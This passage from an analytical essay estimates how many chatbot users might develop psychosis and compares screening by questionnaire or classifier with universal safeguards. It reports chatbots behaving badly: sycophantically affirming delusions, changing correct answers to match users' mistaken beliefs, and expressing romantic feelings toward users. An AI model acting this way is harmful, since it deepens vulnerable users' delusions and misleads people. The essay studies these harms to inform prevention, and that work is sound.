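This central count also depends little on users' sex. McGrath and colleagues found delusional experiences in 1.4% of women and 1.3% of men, so the count would be 14 million if all users were women and 13 million if all were men. The count for any psychotic experience would vary more, from 50 million if all users were men to 66 million if all were women, because women reported more hallucinations. Both counts depend more on which countries users live in. If all users lived in the poorest group of countries, 9 million would have had a delusional experience and 32 million any psychotic experience. If all lived in the middle-income group, the figures would be 17 million and 72 million.

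### New illness expected without any chatbot effect

Some users will develop a psychotic disorder for reasons that have nothing to do with chatbots. At Jongsma and colleagues' average rate of 26.6 new cases per 100,000 people a year, a billion users would have 266,000 new cases a year, or about 5,100 a week. The margin of error is 220,000 to 317,000 a year.

Many of these people would resemble the published cases. In Buck and Maheux's survey, 13.4% of users turned to a chatbot several times a day. If the same share of the 266,000 did so, about 35,600 heavy users would become psychotic each year by coincidence.

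If one in a hundred of these 35,600 people, or someone close to them, contacted a support group, the group would receive about 180 reports in six months. The Human Line Project collected 185 usable reports in about the same time. The one-in-a-hundred rate is invented, but it shows that coincidence alone could produce that many reports.

News stories often stress that the person had no history of psychosis, but this is weak evidence against coincidence. A first episode always happens to someone with no such history, so most of the 266,000 would fit the same description. Better evidence would come from the details of a case, such as a log in which the chatbot introduces the central idea of the delusion and the person adopts it only later.

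The 266,000 figure is more uncertain than its margin of error suggests. Of the 177 studies that Jongsma and colleagues reviewed, 140 took place in Europe, 11 in Asia and two in Africa, but many chatbot users live in Asia and Africa. Incidence varied about tenfold between settings, but the margin of error describes only the average. The review also covered only people aged 18 to 64, so it doesn't show how many teenagers under 18 become ill.

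Rates also depend heavily on how researchers find cases. Some studies count people who contact a particular service for the first time, while others use registers that cover a whole health system. Jongsma and colleagues found that rates of schizophrenia were about 2.5 times as high in register studies. For the wider group of psychotic disorders without prominent mania or depression, rates were nearly ten times as high, though the true ratio could be anywhere from about 3 to 32. Registers include patients a single service would miss, but many of the register studies didn't check the recorded diagnoses, so some of the extra cases could be mistakes. On balance, 266,000 is more likely to be too low than too high.

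It also leaves out people who are already ill. If users were typical of the population, about 4 million of a billion would have a psychotic disorder. If one in ten of them got worse in a given year for ordinary reasons, that would add another 400,000 people who might have been talking to a chatbot at the time.

### Adding a chatbot effect

If heavy chatbot use raises the risk of psychotic disorder, a short formula gives the number of extra cases:

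excess = baseline × *p* × (RR − 1)

The baseline is the number of new cases expected without any chatbot effect, *p* is the share of users who are heavy users, and RR is the relative risk, meaning heavy users' risk divided by the risk the same people would have without heavy use. Without an effect, heavy users would account for baseline × *p* of the cases. An effect multiplies that number by RR and leaves everyone else's cases unchanged, so the excess is baseline × *p* × (RR − 1).

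As an example, suppose that heavy use raises the risk by half, which makes RR 1.5. This is an assumption and not a finding.

With *p* at 13.4%, there are 134 million heavy users, and 35,600 of them would become ill each year anyway. If chatbots raise their risk by half, about 53,500 would become ill, an excess of about 17,800 cases a year. Even among heavy users, two out of three new cases would have happened without the chatbot. Raising every user's risk by 6.7% would also add 17,800 cases, so we can't tell from the total whether the harm is concentrated in a few people or spread over everyone.

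Both inputs are uncertain, so the table varies them.

| Share of heavy users (*p*) | RR = 1.1 | RR = 1.5 | RR = 2 | RR = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,300 | 6,700 | 13,300 | 26,600 |
| 13.4% | 3,600 | 17,800 | 35,600 | 71,300 |
| 30% | 8,000 | 39,900 | 79,800 | 159,600 |

The estimates differ by a factor of 120. A small effect on many people can do more harm than a larger effect on a few. For example, a 10% rise in risk among 30% of users causes more cases than a 50% rise among 5% of users.

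An extra 17,800 cases would raise incidence among users from 26.6 to 28.4 per 100,000, well within Jongsma and colleagues' margin of error (22.0 to 31.7). Raising incidence above 31.7 would take about 51,000 extra cases, and only three of the twelve estimates in the table are that high. If 13.4% of users are heavy users, their risk could more than double without taking incidence outside that range.

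Clinicians' impressions are an even weaker check. John Torous's experience makes a doubling of first episodes unlikely, but if only 13.4% of people used chatbots heavily, heavy use would have to multiply those users' risk by about 8.5 to double the total. Heavy use could therefore have quite large effects on their risk without doubling first episodes overall.

Researchers could detect an increase more easily by following one country over time, since the published range reflects differences between places and methods. A register that covered ten million chatbot users and counted cases the same way every year would record about 2,660 new cases in a normal year and 2,840 with the assumed effect. Such a total typically varies by about 50 cases by chance, so the increase would probably be visible. Finding its cause would be harder, since a 7% rise could also come from a change in diagnostic habits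 or a new clinic that finds patients earlier.

The 17,800 cases correspond to about 1 in 56,000 users a year, which is between the strict (1 in 100,000) and loose (1 in 10,000) rates that Scott Alexander derived from the Astral Codex Ten survey. The agreement means little, because a different assumed RR would have produced a different number.

### Andy Masley's base-rate argument

Andy Masley (2025), a blogger who calls himself a critic of AI, used base rates to argue in *Stories of AI turning users delusional don't make sense* that press reports of deluded users should not be surprising. He was responding mainly to stories about people who believed that ChatGPT was God. He describes his figures as very rough guesses.

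Masley began with the 24 million people worldwide with schizophrenia and the 40 million with bipolar disorder. One study found religious delusions in 25–39% of patients with schizophrenia and 15–22% of those with mania or bipolar disorder, which gives 12 to 18 million people. He chose 18 million because other disorders can also cause religious delusions. That is 1 in 444 of the world's 8 billion people. At that rate, a billion weekly chatbot users would include about 2.25 million people prone to such delusions.

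He assumed that 10,000 users believe a chatbot is God. He based this on an article whose headline mentioned "tens of thousands" of believers, though he couldn't read most of it because of a paywall. Ten thousand is 1 in 100,000 weekly users, far below 2.25 million.

By these sums, a billion users could include thousands with delusions even if chatbots had no effect, so thousands of cases would not prove that chatbots cause delusions. Delusions can evidently involve AI even when the person hasn't talked to a chatbot. In hospital records from Vanderbilt, delusions that involved AI without any recorded chatbot use were as common as psychosis that a chatbot had made worse.

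But this calculation can't show that there are fewer cases than base rates predict, because the 2.25 million includes everyone prone to religious delusions, and most of them would never come to believe that a chatbot is God. If 1 in 100 would do so without any encouragement, Masley should expect 22,500 cases, and 10,000 would be fewer than predicted. If only 1 in 1,000 would, the prediction falls to 2,250, and 10,000 would be more than four times that. Nobody knows the right fraction, and the 10,000 is also a guess rather than a count.

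The argument also leaves out harm to people already prone to delusions. If chatbots made the beliefs of a tenth of the 2.25 million firmer or more distressing, 225,000 people would be worse off, even if none of them believed that a chatbot is God. The number of users prone to delusions would stay the same.

Masley argues that groups of believers seemed to grow in April and May 2025 because ChatGPT's weekly users roughly doubled around that time, and twice as many users would include twice as many people prone to delusions. This is a good point, but other things changed too. Morrin and colleagues found that most of the harms with a known date in the Human Line Project's reports began between April and September 2025. They note that this could reflect growth in use, but also that in April OpenAI acknowledged an update had made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, and ChatGPT began to draw on earlier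 conversations. The project opened its online form in August 2025, so people may have reported what had happened recently, and only 86 of the 185 reports gave a date. We therefore can't use the timing to tell these explanations apart.

He also compares chatbots with YouTube and with Monster Energy, a drink about which one woman developed a religious delusion. The comparison works for delusions *about* a product, which the manufacturer can hardly prevent. It works less well when the product can reply to users and agree with their delusions, as a chatbot can.

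Masley's most important claim is that these people would have found similar material through Google, as well as communities to encourage them. If that is true of everyone, RR is 1 and there are no excess cases. He argues that ChatGPT endorses wild ideas only after a determined effort by the user, but the tests of chatbots' replies don't support this. Au Yeung and colleagues report that in one test, the models offered a safety intervention in only about 40% of the turns that called for one. These tests don't show whether a chatbot's agreement persuades people more than a search result or an online forum does, and no study has compared them. Masley also objects that safeguards treat adults like children, but that objection doesn't depend on this estimate.

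### The errors that matter most

Vulnerable people are more likely to be heavy users, and ignoring this makes the estimate of excess cases too low. The formula assumes that, without chatbots, heavy users would have had the same risk as everyone else. But 22.0% of Buck and Maheux's high scorers used a chatbot several times a day, compared with 9.9% of low scorers. If high scorers have 3.5 times the low scorers' risk of illness, the ratio that Kaymaz and colleagues found for people with psychotic experiences, then heavy users are 13.4% of all users but would account for 17.0% of the cases expected without a chatbot effect. With RR at 1.5, the excess would be 22,600 cases instead of 17,800. It would be higher still if vulnerable people also responded more strongly to the same amount of use.

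The same link would instead make the estimate too high if researchers took the relative risk from a simple comparison of heavy and light users. With the numbers above, heavy users would have 1.3 times the other users' risk even if chatbots had no effect. Putting that 1.3 into the formula would give about 11,000 excess cases a year that chatbots had not caused. To avoid this, a study would have to compare heavy users with equally vulnerable people who use chatbots less.

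The counts of susceptible users could be too high or too low, because the surveys didn't measure how people respond to a chatbot. *Chatbot psychosis* (Kumari and Otermans, 2026) suggests that loneliness, low self-esteem and stress probably make people more susceptible, but none of the definitions in the table of susceptible users includes these directly. If half of the 13 million were unaffected by chatbots but 1% of everyone else could be affected in a bad month, the true count would be about 16 million, most of whom would never have reported a delusional experience to an interviewer.

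Counting only new illness makes the estimate of harm too low. Eleven of the 28 Vanderbilt patients whose psychosis a chatbot had worsened were not in their first episode, so a count of new cases would miss them. It could also miss many of the first-episode patients, because the formula counts only people who would otherwise have stayed well, and Bergson and colleagues judged that a chatbot had set off the symptoms in only three cases.

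The balance seems different in the reports to the Human Line Project. Clinicians who read them suspected a new mental illness in 44.9% and thought an existing one had worsened in 11.4%. These figures cover all mental illness, though, and the clinicians often disagreed about which cases were new. People may also be less likely to blame a chatbot when a relative has been ill for years.

Even if only a small share of people who are already ill got worse, they could be as numerous as the new cases. If the 4 million users with a psychotic disorder used chatbots as often as Buck and Maheux's high scorers, 880,000 of them would use chatbots several times a day. If this heavy use made just 1 in 50 of them worse each year, 17,600 people would be affected, almost the same as the 17,800 new cases. Both numbers depend on assumed effects, but leaving out existing patients could halve an estimate of the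 total harm.

Finally, chatbots change faster than researchers can study them. Estimates that draw on cases from 2025 are probably too high for people who now use more cautious models. Bergson and colleagues cite simulations in which GPT-4o did particularly badly in long conversations, while the newer GPT-5.2 Instant was more likely to challenge delusional ideas. A later update could make chatbots more agreeable again, as happened in April 2025, and estimates from a cautious period would then be too low.

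Growth in use can offset improvements in the models. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in July 2025 and now has 1.2 billion. If the share of heavy users stayed the same and their relative risk was 1.5 in July 2025, that relative risk would have to fall to about 1.3 to keep the yearly number of excess cases from rising.

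## Screening users for psychosis risk

If a small share of users bears most of the risk, as on the steep curve of harm, a company could try to identify those users and protect only them. It could also use stronger protections, since fewer people would have to accept them. Hardly anyone would accept a chatbot that shut down for all users at midnight, but that limit might be reasonable for someone who has become ill from lack of sleep before.

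To find vulnerable users, a company could ask everyone at sign-up to fill in a questionnaire about psychotic experiences. It could run users' conversations through a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories. Or it could rely on disclosure, where users report their own vulnerability or a clinician reports it with their agreement.

### Questionnaires

Questionnaires are inexpensive, researchers have compared them with clinical interviews, and users can see what the company is asking. They can also find people whom doctors overlook. *Psychosis-risk screening in different populations using the Prodromal Questionnaire* (Savill, D'Ambrosio and colleagues, 2018) describes a study in which mental health services using the questionnaire found three times as many people at clinical high risk as ordinary referrals did.

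The brief version, the PQ-B, has a reported sensitivity of 88% and specificity of 68% when a distress score of 6 or more counts as a flag. The formula for positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flags that are right, combines these figures with the prevalence:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

The share of flags that are correct equals the share of users flagged correctly divided by the total share flagged. If 1.7% of users are at clinical high risk, the rate that Salazar de Pablo and colleagues found among young people, the PQ-B would correctly flag 88% of them, or 1.5% of all users. It would wrongly flag 32% of the rest, or 31.5% of all users, so only about 4.5% of its flags would be correct. Among a billion users, it would correctly flag 15 million of the 17 million at clinical high risk and wrongly flag 315 million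 others.

The same accuracy gives very different results in other settings:

| Who fills in the PQ-B | Share at clinical high risk | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| People referred to specialist clinics | 86.5% (including some already psychotic) | 95% |
| Patients in clinical settings, mainly mental health services | 19.2% | 40% |
| Young people in general | 1.7% | 4.5% |

The PQ-B's accuracy figures come from a study of 141 people aged 12 to 35 who had been referred to two specialist clinics in California, according to *Hallucinations in Children and Adolescents*. Of these, 86.5% were at high risk or already psychotic, so the specificity was calculated from the other 19 people, 13 of whom screened negative. With so few people, the true specificity could be from about 46% to 85%, which would put the predictive value among a billion users between 3% and 9%.

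Savill and colleagues recommend higher cut-offs for people who are not seeking help, but these may not solve the problem. In a study of Nigerian school students, a cut-off of eight distressing experiences had a sensitivity of 89% and a specificity of 67%, so the predictive value at 1.7% prevalence would still be about 4.5%. A 16-item version had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 87% among Chinese college students, which would raise the predictive value to about 10% at the same prevalence. *Neurophysiology for Detection of High Risk for Psychosis* gives a predictive value of 44% for that version, but this figure comes from people who were already seeking help.

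Among young chatbot users, the PQ-B might perform worse than these calculations suggest. In Buck and Maheux's survey, 28% of participants scored 20 or more, so a cut-off of 6 would flag considerably more.

Someone would then have to check which flags were correct. Loewy and Cannon (2010) warn in *The Prodromal Questionnaire, Brief Version (PQ-B)* that the questionnaire doesn't diagnose anything and that a trained clinician should interview the people it flags. If each interview took two hours and each interviewer spent 1,600 hours a year interviewing, it would take about 412,000 interviewers a year to interview 330 million people. *Prognostic accuracy and clinical utility of psychometric instruments for individuals at clinical high-risk of psychosis* recommends using questionnaires to decide whom to interview, but describes interviewing even just the people who visit a family doctor as unworkable.

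A correct flag is only weak evidence that a user will become psychotic. Even if 20% of correctly flagged users became psychotic within two years, as in specialist clinics, they would make up fewer than 1 in 100 of all users flagged.

Questionnaire answers given at sign-up also go out of date. The PQ-B asks about the past month, so a user's answers from 2023 reveal little about their state in 2026. Repeating the questionnaire regularly would catch some people whose symptoms began later, but each round would also produce new false alarms.

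### The record of early-detection clinics

Psychiatrists have been trying to identify people before their first episode of psychosis since the 1990s, when researchers in Melbourne developed criteria for clinical high risk. Specialist clinics now treat and monitor people who meet such criteria. These clinics have difficulty reaching future patients, even with trained staff and good interviews.

*Only a small proportion of patients with first episode psychosis come via prodromal services* (Ajnakina, Morgan and colleagues, 2017) is a retrospective study of 338 patients aged 37 or under who had a first episode of psychosis in two south London boroughs between 2010 and 2012. OASIS, one of the world's largest and best-established early-detection clinics, served the area. It accepted referrals from doctors, schools, churches, relatives and young people themselves, and saw the young people within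 a week.

Only 14 of the 338 patients (4.1%) had attended the clinic before they became psychotic. Another 41 (12.1%) were already psychotic when they arrived, and the remaining 283 had never been in contact with it.

The clinic mostly reached people who became ill slowly. The type of onset was known for 11 of the 14, and in eight of those 11, symptoms had built up over six months or more, compared with 36% of the patients who had never been in contact with the clinic. Almost half of the patients without contact entered care through emergency services. Someone like Ms. A, whose first episode developed very quickly, would have had little opportunity to attend such a clinic.

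In *The reality of at risk mental state services*, Yung, Wood and colleagues (2021) defend the clinics and argue that their poor reach calls for more resources. They add that the 4.1% excludes anyone whose psychosis the clinic prevented, because such people never appear among first-episode patients. This is a fair point, but it can't explain most of the gap. Even if the clinic had prevented as many cases as it failed to prevent among the people it saw, it would have reached only 28 of 352 future patients (8%).

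van der Gaag, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *The Staging Model in Psychosis and Preventive Interventions*, cite a higher figure, 13.7%, for Melbourne. They also cite an estimate that 78.3% of patients go through a phase of early symptoms before their first episode, so many more could be found in principle. Doctors treat high blood pressure, they point out, even though most heart attacks happen to people who don't have it. Both groups of defenders include clinicians who helped to develop these services.

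Critics still doubt that clinics for people at risk of psychosis can reach enough of them. *Prevention of psychosis* rejects the charge that the services do harm, but predicts that they will never reach more than a fraction of those at risk. Brown and Griffiths (2025), in *Reimagining psychosis prevention*, note that services in England are expanding but that access remains doubtful for some ethnic minorities. Yung and colleagues reply that people from ethnic minorities were over-represented at the south London clinic compared with the local population. In *The ENTER study (E-DetectioN Tool for Emerging Mental DisoRders)*, researchers are also trying to find people at risk by screening the general population online.

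Screening is useful only if it leads to something that helps the people it identifies. Van der Gaag and colleagues review trials of cognitive behavioural therapy for people at clinical high risk of psychosis. Most of the analyses that compared the therapy directly with control treatments found that it roughly halved the number who became psychotic within a year. Two analyses that compared many treatments at once found none superior, which the reviewers attribute to a shortage of trials. For chatbot users, the equivalent of treatment would be a more cautious chatbot, and nobody has yet shown how much that protects them.

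Unlike a clinic, a chatbot company can screen people at risk without first persuading them to make an appointment, because they may already be using its chatbot.

### Classifiers

Suppose a hypothetical classifier has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, and 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, as OpenAI estimated. Among a billion users, 700,000 would show such signs, and the classifier would flag 630,000 of them. It would also wrongly flag 1% of the other 999.3 million, or about ten million people. Only about 6% of its flags would be right, even though it would wrongly flag a much smaller share of healthy people than the PQ-B does. For half the flags to be right, its specificity would have to be 99.94%.

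If the classifier ran every week and its false alarms fell randomly among healthy users, it would flag 41% of them at least once in a year. In practice, many of the false alarms would involve the same people, such as horror writers and students of religion.

A classifier can detect changes in a person over time, which a single questionnaire can't. A man who once mentions that his neighbour's porch light is flashing may be joking. If he brings it up every night, at greater length and with fewer doubts, the pattern is more worrying than any single message. A classifier could, in principle, estimate preoccupation from how often and at what hour a subject comes up.

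The company could reduce wrong flags by acting only when the classifier flags a user in two separate weeks. If a healthy user flagged in one week has a one-in-ten chance of being flagged in the other, wrong flags would fall from ten million to one million. If the 700,000 users who are ill showed signs in both weeks and the classifier had a 90% chance of detecting them each time, it would find 567,000 of them, and about 36% of the users flagged in both weeks would be ill.

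A rule that waited for a second week would have acted too late to help Ms. A, who was in hospital within hours of her conversation about "digital resurrection". A company could respond gently to the first flag and save stronger measures for repeated ones.

The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what happens after a user is flagged. When 6% of flags are correct, there are about 16 wrong flags for every correct one. Acting on them is worthwhile if the benefit to one person who is ill outweighs the harm to 16 who aren't. A gentler reply could easily meet this condition if it helps at all, but a call to the police could not.

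A gentle reply might do little harm when screening wrongly flags a user. In OpenAI's example, a frightened user writes that aircraft are targeting them and stealing their thoughts. The reply takes the fear seriously, explains that no outside force can steal thoughts, offers a calming exercise and suggests talking to a clinician or friend. A novelist who received this reply while drafting a scene would probably just be annoyed.

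Some false alarms would be more serious. A woman whose former partner really is following her might get the reply that stress can make ordinary things seem threatening. If she believed it, she could put off going to the police. A cautious reply therefore has to leave open whether a plausible fear is justified, and it can be firm only about impossible claims.

### Detection in use at OpenAI

In October 2025, OpenAI announced that it had trained ChatGPT to better recognize signs of distress, respond calmly and guide people towards professional care. It also moved sensitive conversations that began with other models to safer ones. These measures depend on detecting distress. The announcement also described reminders to take a break during long sessions, which depend only on how long the session has lasted.

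OpenAI's announcement gives no error rates, but its weekly estimate of 0.07% of users can be used to set a rough limit on false alarms. If 0.07% is the share of users its system flagged, the system wrongly flagged at most about 0.07% of healthy users. Its specificity would then be at least about 99.93%, but most of its flags could still be wrong. The hypothetical classifier would flag 1.06% of users each week, about 15 times the share OpenAI reported.

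OpenAI reported that an automated test on more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations rated 92% of the updated model's replies as following the company's guidelines, compared with 27% for the previous version. These percentages don't measure how many psychotic users ChatGPT recognizes. OpenAI also reported that clinicians agreed with one another about whether a reply was desirable in only 71% to 77% of cases. Deciding from text alone whether a stranger is deluded is probably no easier, which would limit the accuracy of any classifier trained on such judgements.

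Similar software might also do worse in everyday use than in research. In the chat logs of 19 people who had had delusions, human raters agreed with about two thirds of the software's "delusional" labels on user messages. Delusional messages are much rarer in ordinary conversations, so a larger share of the labels would be wrong there unless messages about things like recipes and homework are much easier to classify.

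Olisaeloka and colleagues suggest that companies also look for very intensive use and respond in proportion, for example by prompting users to take a break or go to sleep. This intrudes less on privacy because a program can count hours of use without reading the conversations. But intensive use is a weak sign by itself, since most of Buck and Maheux's high scorers didn't use a chatbot several times a day. Use that continues through the night might be a better signal.

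### Disclosure

Disclosure avoids most false alarms because people usually know whether a doctor has diagnosed them with a psychotic illness. It also lets people choose their own protections. Someone who has recovered from an episode could ask for a chatbot that keeps no memory of earlier conversations, stops at 11 p.m. and won't discuss messages from the dead. They could set these limits while well, knowing they might want to remove them when ill.

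Ms. A had no diagnosis of psychosis to disclose before her first episode, so this approach would have missed her at that point. A protected account after that episode might have made her second less likely, although ChatGPT was already encouraging her much less by then.

Of the 28 Vanderbilt patients whose psychosis a chatbot had made worse, 16 had been in a psychiatric hospital before. Staff could have discussed chatbots with them then, if the stay came after chatbots became available. The share with an earlier psychiatric stay would be lower among people whose chatbot-worsened psychosis never brings them to a hospital.

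Olisaeloka and colleagues recommend that clinicians routinely ask patients with new psychosis about chatbots, including what they use them for, how much they trust them and whether they use them more when they can't sleep. They also suggest involving families in safety plans. Screening might also start in child and adolescent services. Talukder, Murray and colleagues cite Finnish research suggesting that a substantial share of people at risk of psychosis attend these services earlier in life.

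The main weakness of protected accounts is that few people may choose them. Roughly 4 million of every billion users have a psychotic disorder. If one in ten of them chose a protected account, 400,000 people would have one. The invented classifier would correctly flag more people, 630,000 in a week, but it would also make ten million mistakes. People with pleasant delusions would be especially hard to reach with protected accounts.

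### Privacy, stigma and evasion

A questionnaire or classifier creates a guess about a person's mental health that they may never have asked for. Most of the ten million people flagged by mistake would have nothing wrong with them, yet a record of the flag could embarrass them in a data leak or a court case. A company could reduce this risk by adjusting the chatbot's reply and then discarding the flag, but it could then no longer watch for change over weeks, which is one of the classifier's main advantages. Deleting flags after a month would be a compromise.

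Critics of early-detection clinics have raised a similar worry, that telling young people they are at risk of psychosis frightens them and exposes them to stigma. Yung and colleagues reply that the shame often begins earlier, with the symptoms, and that many patients are relieved to talk about them. They also discuss a study in which college students who were given an explanation of the term "psychosis risk" viewed people with that label no more negatively than people with anxiety or depression.

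This evidence is only partly reassuring about screening by chatbots. The clinics' patients had sought help, and a clinician could explain the risk over several meetings. A chatbot user who wanted help with a spreadsheet would be told of the risk without warning. Wording also matters. In a study that van der Gaag and colleagues describe, patients and professionals preferred terms such as "pre-diagnostic stage" and considered "ultra-high risk" one of the most stigmatising.

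Consent is harder to handle when a person already feels watched. Olisaeloka and colleagues want chatbots to tell users when and why a safeguard takes effect. But a notice that software has flagged his messages could seem like proof to a man who thinks a company is monitoring his thoughts. If the company hides the flag and he later discovers it, he will have better grounds for suspicion. The company could explain the monitoring to all users when they sign up. During a conversation, the chatbot could then mention only what the user has written and why it is replying cautiously.

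People can also avoid screening. The purpose of the PQ-B's questions is easy to see, and a user who expects restrictions has a reason to answer no. The people in the California study had no such incentive. If three in ten users at clinical high risk hid their experiences, the questionnaire's sensitivity would fall from 88% to 62%, and only about 3% of the users it flagged would be at clinical high risk. Users are less likely to fool a classifier by accident, but they can open a new account, describe a belief as fiction or move to another company's chatbot. To stop people from opening new accounts, a company would have to check every user's identity, which would reduce privacy for all users, though only a few need the protection.

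## Universal safeguards: protecting every user by default

A universal safeguard is a protection built into the chatbot's behaviour for every user. It doesn't require the company to work out who is vulnerable, so it also protects people whom a questionnaire or classifier would miss. But it changes the chatbot for hundreds of millions of people who were never at risk.

### Rose's argument about prevention

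The case for protecting everyone goes back to the British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose. His paper *Sick individuals and sick populations* (1985) contrasted a high-risk approach, which protects susceptible people, with a population approach, which lowers everyone's risk. If 1,000 people each have a 10% chance of falling ill and a million others each have a 0.1% chance, the small group will have about 100 cases and the large one about 1,000. Even preventing every case in the high-risk group would reduce the total by only about 9%.

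Dementia seems to follow this pattern. *How many future dementia cases would be missed* describes research on four risk scores in which 84% to 91% of later cases arose among people classed as normal risk. Other diseases don't follow it. *Gains in life expectancy in the Australian population*, which compares anti-smoking measures, notes that targeting can be more efficient when many cases come from a high-risk group.

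Rose also explained why a cause can go undetected when everyone has the same exposure. All of Scotland has soft water, so comparing sick and healthy Scots could not show whether soft water contributes to heart disease, only who was susceptible for other reasons. Rose pointed out that the link appeared only in data from regions where water hardness varied more. Similarly, if every chatbot were equally sycophantic, a comparison of deluded and healthy users might point to lost sleep or family history, and sycophancy would seem irrelevant.

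Sycophancy could be harmful even though most users stay well. In *Economic and social determinants of disease*, Marmot gives the example of a study of British civil servants in which age, smoking and employment level together explained only 7% of the individual differences in deaths from lung cancer, yet 95% of those deaths occurred in smokers.

### The same argument about psychosis

Robin Murray, Anthony David and Olesya Ajnakina applied this reasoning to psychosis in *Prevention of psychosis*. They argue that early-detection clinics don't reduce people's exposure to the causes of psychosis, so new patients keep appearing. The clinics also can't reach people with no warning phase. In one study, 32% of patients with a first episode had no milder psychotic symptoms beforehand.

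The population attributable fraction, the share of cases that would not occur if a risk factor disappeared, helps in choosing what to prevent. For high-potency cannabis, it was about 12% across 11 European sites, 30% in London and 50% in Amsterdam. If 13.4% of chatbot users are heavy users and heavy use raises their risk by 50%, as in the earlier example, the fraction for heavy chatbot use would be about 6%. Unlike the cannabis figures, which are based on measured risks, this estimate is based on an assumed increase in risk.

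Murray and his co-authors recommend campaigns about cannabis but not changes to town planning, even though psychosis is more common in cities, because nobody knows what about cities raises the risk. By their standard, a good target is a probable cause that someone can change. Chatbot sycophancy is easy to change, since a few companies could reduce it for a billion people, but the evidence that it causes illness is much weaker than the evidence about cannabis. Murray and his co-authors also think it unreasonable to wait for absolute proof, and that argument is more persuasive when the measure is easy to carry out.

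Yung and colleagues, who defend the clinics, had accused Ajnakina and colleagues of "binary thinking" in an earlier round of the debate. They argue that helping people at risk reach care is itself a form of public health. They cite the same study of first episodes but stress that most patients did have early symptoms. They also point out that within a year, 22% of people at clinical high risk became psychotic, while only 5–10% of people with pre-diabetes develop diabetes. This comparison supports clinics more than it supports screening by chatbot companies, because the 22% figure comes from people who sought help and met interview criteria.

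The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Murray and his co-authors deny wanting to close the clinics, but they worry that extra funding for the clinics would take money from the care of people who are already ill. Brown and Griffiths want a public health strategy alongside the clinics. A chatbot company could combine the two approaches more easily than a health service could, because changing a chatbot's default behaviour doesn't take staff away from patients.

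### Whether a continuum favours universal protection

In this debate, the researchers who favour protecting everyone are not necessarily those who think psychosis lies on a continuum, with everyone slightly vulnerable. David argues for universal prevention and is a prominent critic of the continuum model. Yung and colleagues defend targeted clinics but favour a "staging" model, which places each patient on a continuum of illness and adjusts the treatment accordingly.

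The model doesn't settle the matter, because a smooth distribution of symptoms is compatible with all three curves of harm. The 6.2% of users with psychotic experiences or a psychotic disorder would suffer 28% of the harm if the curve were a straight line, about 76% if it were steep, and all of it if there were a threshold at psychotic disorder.

Universal protection could be the better choice even if psychosis were not on a continuum. If only a distinct group of people could become deluded, but nobody could identify them in advance, a company would have to protect every user in order to protect that group.

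### The break-even point

The harm that a targeted measure prevents depends on three numbers:

harm prevented = share of harm that falls on vulnerable users × share of those users found × share of their harm prevented

The PQ-B questionnaire has a reported sensitivity of 88% for clinical high risk. Suppose a questionnaire identifies the same share of vulnerable users, and giving them a more cautious chatbot prevents an assumed 80% of their chatbot-related harm. If vulnerable users suffer 21% of all such harm, this targeted measure prevents 15% of the total (0.21 × 0.88 × 0.80). If they suffer 80% of it, the measure prevents 56%. A universal measure is better only if it prevents a larger share of the total than the targeted one.

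The table also shows what happens if three in ten vulnerable users hide their experiences, and if the stronger protection goes to everyone the questionnaire flags, including the 32% of other users it flags by mistake.

| Share of harm that falls on vulnerable users | Prevented: only correct flags count | Prevented: three in ten hide their experiences | Prevented: wrong flags count too |
|---|---|---|---|
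| 21% | 15% | 10% | 35% |
| 50% | 35% | 25% | 48% |
| 80% | 56% | 39% | 61% |

In the last column, where vulnerable users suffer only 21% of the harm, more than half of the harm the questionnaire prevents is among users it wrongly flags as vulnerable. Because the questionnaire flags a third of all users, it already works partly like a universal safeguard, but it also tells many healthy people they may be at risk.

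The calculation treats all harm as equally serious. If vulnerable users tend to suffer worse harm, such as a long hospital stay, the calculation underestimates the benefit of the targeted measure.

### Where chatbot-related cases come from

The 21% is the estimated share of ordinary new psychotic illness that arises in people who had already reported psychotic experiences. The share could be quite different for chatbot-related harm, and the clinical evidence leans towards a higher one. Of the 28 Vanderbilt patients, 16 had been in a psychiatric hospital before, and the chatbot had worsened existing symptoms in 18. But the researchers searched only the records of people in mental health care, so they were bound to find mostly vulnerable people.

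Scott Alexander's survey of his readers' friends and relatives avoids that problem. Of the 60 people whose cases he considered genuine, 19 (32%) already had a psychotic illness or bipolar disorder, and another 19 had a major risk factor, bringing the total to 63%. With these shares, the targeted measure would prevent 23% or 44% of the harm. Because there are so few cases, the true shares could easily be ten points higher or lower.

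Even the 44% figure probably overstates how well screening would work. Alexander's risk factors included drug use and an obsession with conspiracy theories, and a questionnaire about psychotic experiences would miss some people with those risk factors. Vulnerability is also easier to recognise after a breakdown than before it. The evidence therefore points to a share well above 21%, but is too weak to establish one near 80%.

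### What a company can build in for everyone

The most basic measure is to train the chatbot to be less sycophantic. OpenAI says that to change ChatGPT's replies in sensitive conversations, it wrote guides to good and bad replies, asked clinicians to review them, trained the model further, tested the results and repeated the process. Clinicians also wrote ideal replies.

Sycophancy is hard to remove because it affects more than conversations about mental health. Au Yeung and colleagues cite a test on mathematical and medical questions in which models changed a correct answer to match a user's mistaken belief 14.7% of the time. In another test, models often gave in within a few turns, and training meant to make them behave well made this worse.

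A narrower rule is not to affirm delusional claims. Under OpenAI's guidelines, the model should avoid affirming "ungrounded beliefs that potentially relate to mental or emotional distress". If a man asks for help decoding a message in the flickering of his neighbour's porch light, the chatbot could suggest a loose connection, decline to look for a message and ask how he has been sleeping. However, the guideline may not cover every delusion, because a user who is happy to believe they are a prophet may not seem distressed.

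Companies can also limit claims of sentience. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study by JCOTS, a technology commission of Virginia's legislature, suggests a default version that avoids personal pronouns and simulated empathy, with a more human-like version only for users who create an account. Models already differ in how intimate their replies are. In DelusionEval, the test that used real conversations with people who had delusions, Moore and colleagues found relationship-building behaviour, such as expressing romantic feelings for the user, in 53.4% of replies from Grok 4.20, 36.0% from GPT-4o and 11.1% from GPT-5.4.

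Finally, the chatbot can suggest breaks in long sessions. Breaks might protect sleep, but a long conversation history makes delusional replies more likely, and that history remains when the user returns to the same conversation. Suggesting a new conversation might help more.

Reminders would also miss people who use chatbots often but briefly, as some of the high scorers in Buck and Maheux's survey probably did. Someone who checks a suspicion with ChatGPT for ten minutes, 20 times a day, would never see a reminder that appears after three hours of continuous use.

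### Evidence that these measures work

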